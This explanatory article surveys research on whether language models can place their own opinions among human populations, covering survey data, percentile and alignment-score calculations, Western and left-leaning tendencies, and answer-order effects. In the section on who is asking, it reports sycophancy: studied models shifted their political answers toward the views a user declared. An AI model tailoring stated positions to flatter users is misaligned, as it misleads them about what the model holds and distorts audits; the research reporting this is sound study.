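# Can language models accurately locate their own views relative to human populations?

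## What it means for a model to locate its views

A language model is a computer program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, how a text continues. People ask chatbots that run on language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, for opinions as well as facts. A user might ask whether a country should admit more immigrants or whether religion belongs in politics, and then ask how common the model's answer is in the United States, Egypt or Japan. The reply to the second question is a *self-placement*, the model's report of where its position falls among the answers that a population gives. A self-placement can be checked for accuracy, even though the opinion itself may have no correct answer, because survey organizations have asked people in those countries many of the same questions.

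### How a model comes to have an answer

Developers first train a model only to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of human writing, a stage called pretraining. This teaches the model a good deal about opinion, since a letter to the editor that opens with a complaint about taxes is far more likely to continue in some ways than in others. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, call the result a "statistical prior over human opinions". A model at this stage can continue a speech by a socialist or by a monarchist, and there is no more reason to treat one speaker's views as the model's own than the other's.

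Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Usually the model first learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then learns from pairs of answers, one better and one worse (preference optimization). Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that pretraining leaves a model able to simulate many characters, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, the answer to an opinion question comes from the Assistant, whose traits predict much of its behaviour. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is.

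The Assistant's opinions depend heavily on the example answers it is trained on. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked small open models 550 value-laden questions at several points during post-training, and had GPT-4o classify each response as supportive, opposed or neutral. When they trained one Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, its probability of giving a neutral response on immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. When they instead trained the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, that probability barely rose, while its probability of giving a supportive response rose by 0.15. Subsequent preference optimization with standard data changed the models' opinions little, apparently because the better and worse answers in each pair tended to take the same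 side.

Models also do not take on opinions in proportion to how often they appear in the training data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions on which the majorities of two American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree. They built training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. On questions covered in training, a training set that leaned moderately toward one group produced a model that leaned more strongly toward it when answering directly. Letting the model reason before answering removed much of this difference.

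Developers also set rules for how their models handle opinions. OpenAI tells its models to be objective by default and not to push an agenda on users. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, tells them to offer balanced perspectives on controversial topics by default, but business customers can switch this off.

### Whether these are "views"

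Researchers differ over how literally to take the word "views" when it is applied to a model. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, an early comparison of models with American polls, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) use "LM opinions" only for brevity. They think a model has no opinions of its own and reflects those of the people who helped make it. In *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) borrow a social science definition in which an attitude requires an object, an evaluation and an agent who makes it, and they treat the model as the agent. They also allow that a model may be a superposition of many people's perspectives. Marks and colleagues consider it risky to ascribe beliefs to the network but sensible to ascribe them to the Assistant, much as readers do with a character in a story.

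A self-placement can be checked without settling this dispute, because the check needs only the answers a model gives when asked directly. A model's *stated position* is the answer, or the spread of answers, it gives to an opinion question. Bhatia and colleagues similarly define a model's value on a topic as the average probability that its responses support it, oppose it or stay neutral.

Some outputs fall outside the definition. If a user asks for a persuasive essay against the death penalty, the essay isn't evidence of the model's position. Anthropic distinguishes sincere assertions, which are first-person claims that something is true, from performative assertions, which both sides know are not such claims. Refusals are harder to classify. If an assistant declines to take sides on abortion, its response can't be placed on a scale from disagree to agree. Santurkar and colleagues exclude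 refusals by both people and models from the distribution of answers and compare them separately.

### The human yardstick

A claim that a view is common in a country is a claim about a *population distribution*, the share of people there who choose each answer to a question. Surveys estimate this distribution, and much of the research on language models relies on two sources of survey data.

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organization, runs the American Trends Panel, a standing group of U.S. adults whom it recruits by writing to a random sample of home addresses. Pew's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) describes an August 2026 round in which 5,166 of 5,602 sampled panel members answered. The margin of sampling error was plus or minus 1.6 percentage points for all respondents and 7.5 points for the 252 aged about 25 or younger.

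The 92% response rate in that round makes the survey's coverage look better than it was. Only 12% of people had responded to the recruitment surveys, 74% of those Pew then invited agreed to join, and 40% of those who joined were still active. Multiplying these four rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3%. Pew corrects for the missing people by giving more weight to respondents from under-represented groups, so that the sample matches outside figures on age, education, race, party and several other traits. To estimate the population distribution, researchers add up the weights of everyone who chose each answer. Weighting cannot show whether the people who never replied differ in ways those traits don't capture.

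Pew also surveys other countries. *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 42,151 people in 36 countries, including Japan but not Egypt.

The other main source, the World Values Survey, does include Egypt. It is an academic project that began in 1981. According to WVS Indonesia, the survey's national teams interview representative samples, mostly face to face in people's homes, using a standardized questionnaire on democracy, religion, gender equality, immigration and many other topics. The version of the seventh wave that Liu, Kaneko and Chu used covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each. They kept 144 of its questions for language models and dropped unsuitable ones, such as those that require actual experience.

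According to the European Values Study, a partner project, that wave ran from 2017 to 2022. An eighth began in January 2024, and the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)* gives its planned period as 2024 to 2026. The dates matter because opinion can change quickly. In 2022, 83% of Canadians called the United States a reliable partner, and by 2026 Wike and colleagues found that 35% did. The share of Germans who thought that the United States considers other countries' interests fell from 60% to 23% in three years. Views on religion or the family presumably change more slowly. Still, a claim about "what Canadians think" is incomplete without a year, and a model that learned from older text may place itself correctly relative to a population's past opinions but not its current ones.

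### Percentile position

Many survey questions offer answers in an order, from strongly disagree up to strongly agree. For these, *percentile position* gives the place of an answer within a population. Let X be the answer of a person picked at random, and x the answer to locate. Then

percentile position of x = P(X below x) + ½P(X = x)

or, in words, the share of people whose answers lie lower on the scale, plus half the share who give the same answer. The half is there because a four-step scale offers no way to rank people who chose the same step, so the formula counts half of them as below and half as above. One convenient result is that the average position of a country's own people always comes out at 50.

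In an invented country A, 10% of people strongly disagree with a statement, 25% somewhat disagree, 40% somewhat agree and 25% strongly agree. In an invented country B, the shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, in the same order.

| Answer | Share in A | Percentile position in A | Share in B | Percentile position in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 10% | 5 | 40% | 20 |
| Somewhat disagree | 25% | 22.5 | 30% | 55 |
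| Somewhat agree | 40% | 55 | 20% | 80 |
| Strongly agree | 25% | 87.5 | 10% | 95 |

A model that answers "somewhat agree" is at percentile 10 + 25 + 20 = 55 in population A, near the middle. In population B, the same answer is at percentile 40 + 30 + 10 = 80, well towards the agreeing end. "Somewhat disagree" is at the 55th percentile in B, so opposite answers can have the same percentile in different populations.

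Percentile position does not show how many people share an answer. A user who asks whether a view is common may mainly want that share, which for "somewhat agree" is 40% in A and 20% in B. Percentile position shows which side of the public the model is on. This information is lost in an alignment score, which summarizes how close two distributions of answers are as a single number from 0 to 1.

A model may also give different answers when someone repeats a question. Its percentile position is then the average over its answers, each weighted by how often it occurs. If m(x) is the share of the model's answers that fall on x, the formula becomes

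Σ m(x) × [P(X below x) + ½P(X = x)]

with the sum running over all the options. A model that says "somewhat agree" seven times in ten and "somewhat disagree" the other three stands in A at 0.7 × 55 + 0.3 × 22.5, or about 45, and in B at 72.5. The figure is the chance that a random person's answer lies below a random answer from the model, with ties counting half. Like any average it can mislead. A model that strongly disagrees half the time and strongly agrees the other half stands at about 46 in A, close to the middle, without ever having given a moderate answer.

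### The four parts of the task

To place itself correctly for the right reasons, a model must first have a position, meaning answers steady enough across occasions and wordings that there is something to locate. Its description of those answers must match the answers it gives. It must also have a fair estimate of how people in the country in question split, and it must work out where its own position falls within that split.

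Suppose a user asks the model that answers "somewhat agree" where it stands in country B, and it replies the 55th percentile when the correct answer is the 80th. The model may have misreported its answer as "somewhat disagree" and placed that answer correctly, or it may have reported its answer correctly but placed it in country A's distribution instead of B's. Either error gives exactly 55. Errors can also cancel. A model that misreports its answer as "somewhat disagree" and wrongly estimates B's split as 65/30/5/0 would still give the correct 80th percentile. A tester who sees only the final number cannot tell these cases apart and would not know what to fix.

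A model may fail to combine its own view with its estimate of a population's views, even though the arithmetic is trivial. It could state both on request and still answer the question "is your view common there?" with a stock phrase about reasonable people disagreeing.

A useful self-placement also includes a degree of confidence. Testers judge that confidence by its *calibration*, meaning how closely it matches the share of claims that prove true. Suppose a model makes 100 claims such as "most people in Japan would agree with my answer", each with 80% confidence. If about 80 are true, the model is well calibrated at that level; if only 55 are, it is overconfident. A single claim can't show which is the case. A model can also be well calibrated without being informative. If it gives 50% confidence to every claim in a list, and half of them are true, it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't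 help the user tell which claims are true. Testers therefore also use scoring rules, which reward a model for giving true claims higher confidence than false ones.

### Who relies on the answer

Users who are told that most people share a view take this as information about the people around them. But a chatbot that calls its answer mainstream may give the same reply to users in two countries when the description is accurate in only one. Such errors matter more because so many people use chatbots. Anthropic points out that Claude talks with many people at once, so nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

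To measure a model's position directly, auditors, who check models for slant, must give it a long questionnaire (Santurkar and colleagues used 1,498 questions) and find human answers to compare. Asking the model where it stands takes one question and works even for topics that no survey has covered. But the answer is only as reliable as the model's self-knowledge, and a model can acquire a lean without training on any text that describes it. Liu, Xu and colleagues used models with a learned preference for one group's opinions as teachers for smaller models, and the smaller models picked up the preference from training material that contained no explicit opinion questions. An auditor who read that material would have had little reason to suspect a lean. Before relying on a smaller model's own report, the auditor would need to know whether it can report a lean acquired in this way.

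## Measuring where a model stands among human populations

To check a model's self-placement, a tester needs to compare the model's views with the population's. Surveys provide the population's views, but the model's have to be inferred from its own answers. Researchers have three main ways of doing this, which do not always give the same result.

### Reading a model's answers

The simplest way to measure where a model stands is to ask it the same question many times and count the answers. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked ten commercial models 47 questions from the European Social Survey, 20 times each, and took each model's most frequent answer as its position. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time on 77% of the questions it answered, while DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15%. Refusal rates also varied, from under 1% of attempts for Mistral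 Large to 21% for Claude Opus 4.7. To compare the models on equal terms, Wightman and colleagues dropped eight questions that at least one model never answered. Most of these were about controversial topics or specific institutions, on which a user might well want to know a model's position.

Models can also answer in prose, as they would in a real conversation, but researchers then have to interpret each answer. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) put 89 political statements to eleven older models in 30 ways, three times each. They trained a classifier to sort the 88,110 responses, mostly free text, into agreement, disagreement, neutrality and irrelevance. They discarded about a third of the responses because the classifier was less than 90% confident. A third of the wordings reversed the political meaning of the original statement, so a model that agreed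 with everything would show little political lean.

Researchers can read a model's distribution of answers from its token probabilities with a single query, instead of asking the same question many times. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every candidate. If a prompt lists the options as A to D and ends with "Answer:", the probabilities of those four letters form a *token-probability distribution*. In an example from Santurkar and colleagues, a model told to answer as a Democrat was asked whether easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. It gave "a great deal" a log probability of −0.6 and "a fair amount" −0.8, with the other two options below −13. Raising *e* to each of these numbers and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives 55% and 45%, with almost 0% for the other two options. The method works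 only if the developer lets outsiders see the probabilities.

Alternatively, a researcher can ask the model to write out a *verbalized distribution*, which gives a percentage for each answer, say 40% for A, 35% for B, 15% for C and 10% for D. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked models to imitate the opinions of human groups. They found that verbalized distributions were closer to the groups' real distributions than token probabilities or a written-out series of simulated answers were, and called the difference a "knowledge-to-simulation gap". Many later researchers adopted verbalized distributions for this reason, including some who wanted to measure the model's own opinions, though the method is much less suitable for that purpose.

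### From answers to an alignment score

The usual summary of how closely a model resembles a population is the *alignment score* that Santurkar and colleagues introduced. It rests on the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of shifting that turns one distribution into another. Moving 10% of the answers by one step on the scale costs 0.1, and moving them by two steps costs 0.2. With N options in order, the largest possible distance is N − 1, so for a single question

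alignment score = 1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (N − 1)

and the score for a whole survey is the average over its questions. A score of 1 means that the two distributions match exactly.

For ordered answers, the distance is easy to calculate. At each step of the scale, we find the share of answers at or below that step for the model and for the population. We then add up the gaps between the two shares across all the steps. The model from the earlier example answers "somewhat agree" 70% of the time and "somewhat disagree" 30% of the time. The calculation below compares it with the invented countries A and B.

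| Answers up to and including | Model | Country A | Gap | Country B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 0% | 10% | 0.10 | 40% | 0.40 |
| Somewhat disagree | 30% | 35% | 0.05 | 70% | 0.40 |
| Somewhat agree | 100% | 75% | 0.25 | 90% | 0.10 |
| Strongly agree | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Wasserstein distance | | | 0.40 | | 0.90 |

Dividing each distance by 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives alignment scores of 0.87 with A and 0.70 with B. Santurkar and colleagues chose this distance because it respects the order of the answers. Suppose everyone in a country says "a great deal". A model that always says "a fair amount" is much closer to them than one that always says "not at all", but measures that ignore order would rate both as equally far off.

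However, the score does not show the direction of a difference. In a third invented country, C, 20% strongly disagree, 30% somewhat disagree, 30% somewhat agree and 20% strongly agree.

| Model's answers | Alignment score with C | Percentile position in C |
|---|---|---|
| Always "somewhat disagree" | 0.70 | 35 |
| Always "somewhat agree" | 0.70 | 65 |
| Half "strongly disagree", half "strongly agree" | 0.80 | 50 |
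| Same spread as C | 1.00 | 50 |

The first two models get the same score even though they stand on opposite sides of the public. The third scores higher than both because its answers are spread out like the country's. A model with a perfect score is always at the 50th percentile, but one with a poor score can also be there. A tester therefore needs the answers themselves, not just a published alignment score, to check whether a model is right to call itself more liberal than most Canadians.

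Scores from different studies are also hard to compare, since researchers use the same word for different calculations. Wightman and colleagues compare a model's most frequent answer with each survey respondent's and divide the difference by N, while Santurkar and colleagues divide by N − 1. Others use measures that ignore the order of the answers or the overall level of the ratings. A higher score is also not always better because, as Santurkar and colleagues point out, few people would want a model to match a group's racist views.

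### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

The first large comparisons date from 2023 and used models that are long out of use. For OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues used questions from Pew's American Trends Panel to compare nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public and with 60 groups within it. A typical model differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change, and all 60 groups resembled the public more closely than any model did. Training on human feedback made the match worse and moved the models towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. One of the models trained this way, text-davinci-003, assigned more than 99% probability to approving of Joe Biden.

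Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They tested a single Anthropic model, using token probabilities and a similarity measure that ignores the order of the options. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When they asked the questions in Russian, the model's answers were still not closest to those of Russians.

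Durmus and colleagues also found that the model's answers were far more one-sided than any public's. When forced to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. The model is towards the pro-democracy end in every country, but its percentile varies widely. If it always chose democracy, it would be at about the 71st percentile of support for democracy in the United States and the 92nd in Russia.

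### Which countries current models resemble

The Western lean has persisted in newer models. Liu and colleagues' study of 66 countries used verbalized distributions from models that included GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 aligned most closely with the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) and least with Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). Its score with China was not especially high, even though a Chinese company makes it.

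Because the Chinese government requires domestic models to embed socialist values, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, compared the views of Chinese and American models with those of thousands of people from both countries. They gave ten models from each country a questionnaire on moral intuitions and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable, asked each question 20 times, and averaged the answers. All the models resembled the Americans more. On the World Values Survey questions, with similarity measured from −1 to 1, the models' similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for models made in China. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, slightly reduced the lean toward American answers.

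Haslett and colleagues first rescaled the ratings so that every respondent had the same average and spread. This removes some people's tendency to rate everything high, but it also removes real differences in overall permissiveness. Their result therefore shows that a model ranks acts such as divorce and euthanasia much as Americans do, but not whether it finds them as justifiable as Americans do, which must be known to place it at a percentile.

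Wightman and colleagues averaged scores over ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that within Europe the models matched Sweden best and Bulgaria worst, a difference of 0.09. Richer and more educated people matched the models better than poorer and less educated ones, and the widest gap between social groups, 0.05, separated Protestants from Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. The differences between countries barely changed when Wightman and colleagues reweighted respondents to give every country a similar social make-up, which suggests that Sweden's lead doesn't come from having more graduates or fewer believers. Still, a person's country alone explained only 7% to 28% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model, so many Bulgarians agree with a given model more than many Swedes do.

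A model that always picks the middle of the scale can do fairly well on scores of this kind without resembling anyone in particular, because it is never more than half the scale away from anybody. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large tend to answer at the midpoint, and they had the two highest overall scores, 0.745 and 0.708. Wightman and colleagues checked whether some groups matched the models better only because those groups avoid extreme answers. They concluded that this does not explain their main findings, though it may contribute, especially for those two models.

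A different approach places models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which uses ten survey questions to arrange countries along two axes, from survival to self-expression values and from traditional to secular ones. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried this with twelve models, several of them small or old. Two refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten landed in the self-expression half of the map, as earlier GPT models had, but their exact locations were much less certain. On 42% of the model–question pairs, the noise in a model's answers from random variation and reworded instructions was larger than the differences between models. Changing only the tone of the instructions, from neutral to friendly or combative, moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries.

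The lean appears across different surveys, measures and models from several countries, so it is unlikely to be an accident of method. Finer claims, such as that a model is closer to Norwegians than to Danes, need much better evidence than most of these studies can give. Resembling a country's people is also different from knowing what they think, which *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) and other studies examine through models' estimates of national opinion.

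### Answer order

Models may prefer an option because of its letter or its place in the list, which causes much of the imprecision in measuring their views. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) illustrates this with a question about whether a person has given birth in the past year. The model's token probabilities give "yes" 88% when it is option A and 16% when it is option B.

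The standard correction, borrowed from survey research, is to ask the question with the options in every order and average the results, which here gives 52%. A question with four options has 24 orders, and for longer lists researchers use a sample of them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 43 models this way on 25 questions from a U.S. census survey and found that all of them had a bias connected with the letter A, strongest in the small models. After this correction, models without post-training spread their answers almost evenly across the options on every question. GPT-4 came closest to the census results, but its answers were nearer to them than to an even spread on only six of the 25 questions.

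Census questions are an odd test for an assistant, because they ask for facts such as sex or health insurance, which it doesn't have. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also examined the opinion questions in OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA and found a related pattern. The more evenly a group's answers were spread over the options, the better the models seemed to match it. This offers a mundane explanation for a finding from 2023. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that models represented widowed people and people over 65 poorly, and these groups' answers are the least evenly spread of any marital status or age group.

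The order of the options still affects some recent models' choices. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, had open models from three families play the parts of real Chilean, French and Brazilian adults and choose between pairs of policy proposals. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed between 12% and 31% of the choices. In the French and Brazilian tests, the Qwen and Gemma models tended to pick the proposal labelled A and the Ministral model the one labelled B, so a correction that assumes all models favour the same option can't remove the bias.

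Option order seems to matter less for simpler questions. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 43 models to support or oppose policies, bills and court rulings, and shuffling the options made little difference except in the smallest model. A separate test found one extreme case, a version of Mistral Nemo that had not gone through post-training. It supported every policy when "support" came first and opposed every policy when "oppose" did. Averaging over the two orders would make this model look perfectly divided on every issue, when it has no position at all, and Aldahoul and colleagues left it out of their comparison. A corrected average therefore needs to be reported with a measure of how far the answers moved when the order changed.

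### What a model knows and what it answers

Evenly spread opinions also explain why Mongolia came out surprisingly close to DeepSeek-R1 in the ranking of 66 countries. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options, and so are the percentages that models write out. Liu and colleagues had first suggested that the model might have picked up indirect signals about the country from regional media. The same three researchers give the simpler explanation in *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026), where they report that Mongolia ranks second of the 66 for OLMo-3.1-32B, which was trained on virtually no Mongolian text.

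A baseline score measures how well each country matches an imaginary respondent that spreads its answers exactly evenly across the options. The ranking looks very different when OLMo's scores are compared with this baseline.

| Country | Score of an even spread | OLMo's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.800 | 0.892 | 0.092 |
| Mongolia | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.025 |
| Myanmar | 0.750 | 0.767 | 0.017 |

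OLMo matches Mongolia almost as well as it matches the United States, but a respondent with no opinions, whose answers were spread evenly, would match Mongolia nearly as well as OLMo does. The other two models in this comparison, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, also matched the United States better than an even spread did, again by about 0.1, but their advantage for Mongolia was below 0.02.

A more basic problem is that the distribution a model verbalizes may not match the one that determines its answers. Liu and colleagues call the verbalized distribution a knowledge distribution, because it reflects what the model knows about a group's opinions, and the token-probability distribution a behaviour distribution, because it determines what the model goes on to answer. A model set to choose its most probable token will always give the answer with the highest token probability, even if it has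 just written that most people would say something else.

They compared the two distributions on the World Values Survey. On average, the most likely answers differed on 37% of questions when they told the three models to answer as a typical person from a given country, and on 38% when they named no country. The verbalized distributions aligned much better with the countries the models were imitating, scoring 0.84 to 0.88 against 0.77 to 0.80 for the other distributions. But this advantage came almost entirely from the shape of the distributions. Their top answers were about equally close to a country's most common answer.

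On a scale from 0, where all the probability falls on one option, to 1, where it is spread evenly, the countries' distributions averaged 0.77. The verbalized distributions, with no country named, were somewhat more even, at 0.83 to 0.87, and the token probabilities were far more concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51. That concentration is a defect if a researcher wants to simulate a country, but not necessarily if they want to know the model's own position, since an individual who answers a survey question also picks one option and so scores 0.

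To obtain a verbalized distribution, Liu and colleagues asked for percentages based on the model's "understanding of how humans may respond". When the prompt names no country, the question is about people in general, not the model's own opinion, so a model could answer it well while holding quite a different view.

The method used to measure a model's position can change whether its self-placement is judged correct. Suppose a tester asks a model about the statement used for country A, and it writes out a distribution of 35%, 40%, 15% and 10%, from strongly disagree to strongly agree. When asked for its own answer 100 times, it chooses those options 5, 10, 80 and 5 times. The written distribution puts the model at the 28th percentile in country A, while its answers put it at the 51st. If the model describes itself as near the middle there, a tester relying on the written distribution would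 mark a correct self-placement as wrong. The answers are the better standard because they are what users will see and they fit the definition of a stated position.

Liu and colleagues propose a compromise for people who want to simulate groups. They mix the two distributions,

mixture = w × (token probabilities) + (1 − w) × (verbalized distribution)

and choose the weight w so that the mixture stays close to the verbalized shape, with a penalty whenever its top answer is not the one the model would give. They tested this on six models and three datasets. The verbalized distribution had the same top answer as the token probabilities 71.6% of the time, and the mixture 95.6%. The cost was a somewhat worse fit to human opinion. Measured as the share of answers that would have to change to match the real distribution, the error rose from 28.8% to 33.8%.

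When Liu and colleagues ranked the 66 countries again with the mixture, Mongolia fell by 11 places on average, and from second to tenth for OLMo, while the Netherlands rose by 15 and Germany by 12. The top and bottom of the ranking changed little. The United States stayed in the top two for every model, and Myanmar, Egypt, Libya and Iraq stayed at the bottom. They then checked the scores against a test of everyday cultural knowledge, assuming that a model's views should be closer to those of countries it answers questions about accurately. The mixture's scores tracked the test results better than the verbalized scores did in 10 of 12 comparisons. This is modest support, since the test covered only 11 countries. The assumption is also open to doubt, because a model can answer questions about a country accurately and still give opinions that most people there don't share.

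### Averages that hide strong positions

All these scores average over many questions, so opposite extremes can cancel out. A model at the 90th percentile on five issues and the 10th on five others averages 50, the same as a model at the 50th percentile on all ten.

Aldahoul and colleagues argue that something like this lies behind reports that models are politically moderate. They gave models questions that three groups of Americans had already answered: 1,221 votes in Congress, 1,749 Supreme Court cases, and 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 voters. They then placed the people and models on common scales, using political scientists' methods for inferring ideology from voting records.

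The models' relative positions depended on the group they were compared with. Among members of Congress, they fell mostly between the parties on the main left–right dimension, but on the liberal side on civil rights. Among Supreme Court justices, every model stood to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy. Among voters, every model came out on the Democratic side, and a few, including GPT-4o, were well beyond the average strong Democrat. These differences may partly reflect the different questions used for each group, and partly the instructions, since Aldahoul and colleagues told the models to answer as a legislator, a judge or a voter. Either way, a model that calls itself moderate could be right relative to Congress but wrong relative to the electorate.

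Splitting the voter survey by issue reveals strong positions that the overall figure hides. Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. The exceptions differed from model to model. Among the eight models that Aldahoul and colleagues examined most closely, Claude was the most conservative on abortion and Gemini was the most conservative on climate.

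The models' extreme positions are mostly liberal, though. Across all models and issues, roughly half the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. Aldahoul and colleagues also scored each answer as +1 if conservative and −1 if liberal, and calculated the variance of each respondent's 46 answers. This variance equals 1 minus the square of the average score, so it is 1 for an even mix and 0 for a respondent who always takes the same side. The median voter's variance was about 0.79, which corresponds to taking one side on 73% of questions. The models averaged 0.60, or about 82%, close to the figure for strong partisans. Compared with voters, most of these models therefore look more like fairly consistent liberals with a few exceptions than like moderates whose strong views cancel out.

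Before post-training, a language model can score as moderate overall without giving moderate answers. In three model families for which Aldahoul and colleagues could compare versions from before and after post-training, most of the earlier versions stood near the political centre, with a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, but each answer was either support or opposition. All the later versions stood close to strong Democrats.

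Researchers can reduce the problem by reporting issues separately. Faulborn and colleagues give economic and cultural questions their own scores because American opinion fits two left–right dimensions better than one. Even two scores may be too coarse for judging how a model places itself. A model's overall score may support its claim to be liberal by American standards, but that claim would mislead a user who has just asked Mistral Large about policing.

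## Whether a model has one position to report

Mistral Large is liberal on abortion and conservative on policing, but it has a position on each. Self-placement becomes much harder if a model's answer to the same question changes with the person asking, the questionnaire or the language. The model could then place one of its answers correctly and still mislead a user who had received a different one.

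### Who is asking

People adjust their answers to whoever is interviewing them, and survey researchers have long treated this as a source of error. Language models similarly tend to agree with the views a user seems to hold, a habit known as sycophancy. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) examined how much of the models' well-known left lean comes from this habit. They gave three political questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and collected 30,990 responses.

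All six models leaned left on all three questionnaires when they had no information about the asker. On the 500 Pew questions that most divide the American parties, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70% to 77% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel then added one sentence before each question: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share of answers closer to Democrats' fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, to between 14% and 43%. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 moved furthest.

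When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat instead, the share rose only to between 85% and 93%. The shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left, measured by the average change in Wasserstein distance. This is partly because a model whose answers already match the Democrats' on three quarters of the items can't move much further left. Törnberg and Schimmel think it is also because a bare survey question already suggests a left-leaning asker. They took the 30 most partisan questions and had the models predict which answer the asker wanted before giving their own. With no asker described, the models predicted the Democrats' answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a declared progressive and 19% for a declared conservative. In a separate test, 94% of the models' descriptions of the likely asker mentioned a researcher, a pollster or an academic. On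 this reading, much of what audits record as a model's politics is an adjustment to the kind of person it assumes is asking.

The expected-answer test has another possible explanation. A model with left-leaning views of its own might name the Democrats' answer as the expected one because it rates that answer as better. Törnberg and Schimmel treat these reports as evidence of how models interpret the prompt, not of what produces their answers. They also point out that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80), whereas a model with settled convictions should resist moving. This is weak evidence because it comes from only six models. The same pattern would also appear if every model interpreted the opening sentence as a request for conservative answers, because those that started further left would have further to move. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that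 this kind of instruction-following probably explains some of the shift, but not all of it.

The rival reading is that the lean is real and the models merely drop it for conservatives. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the lean is real, and some of their results support this. The Political Compass Test, one of the three questionnaires, has 36 statements on which agreement counts as right-wing and only 20 on which it counts as left-wing, so a model that agreed with everything would come out slightly to the right, but all six models came out on the left. Stronger evidence is that the lean barely changed when the asker was a student doing civics homework, a retiree with a survey from the mail or an "ordinary American". On the 30 most partisan questions, these three askers moved the answers by 0.04 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, while the conservative Republican moved them by 0.47.

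The left lean appears with a fairly wide range of ordinary users, but in most of these models it disappears when the user says they are conservative. A model's description of itself as left of centre by American standards may therefore match its usual answers, even if it gives right-of-centre answers to the user who asked.

### Questionnaires and ballots

Two reasonable measures of political views can place the same model differently, even with the same asker. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, showed this with two Swiss sources. The first is Smartvote, an online questionnaire that parliamentary candidates fill in so that voters can compare answers with them. Barmettler gave its 75 questions to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament. All the models fell in a small region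 to the left of the average member. They generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens, and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

The second source is Swiss national ballots, for which the government sends voters a booklet explaining each proposal. Barmettler gave models the official summaries of 48 proposals from 2021 to 2026, had them vote yes or no, and compared their votes with the parties' recommendations. Eight leading models answered often enough to analyse. On the Smartvote questionnaire, they had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre party. On the ballots, they agreed with the Centre party 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. A model's place on the questionnaire also did not predict which side it would favour on the ballots. The rank correlation was −0.25, where 1 means the two orderings match, 0 means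 they are unrelated and −1 means one reverses the other. With only eight models, however, the analysis could have detected only a very strong link.

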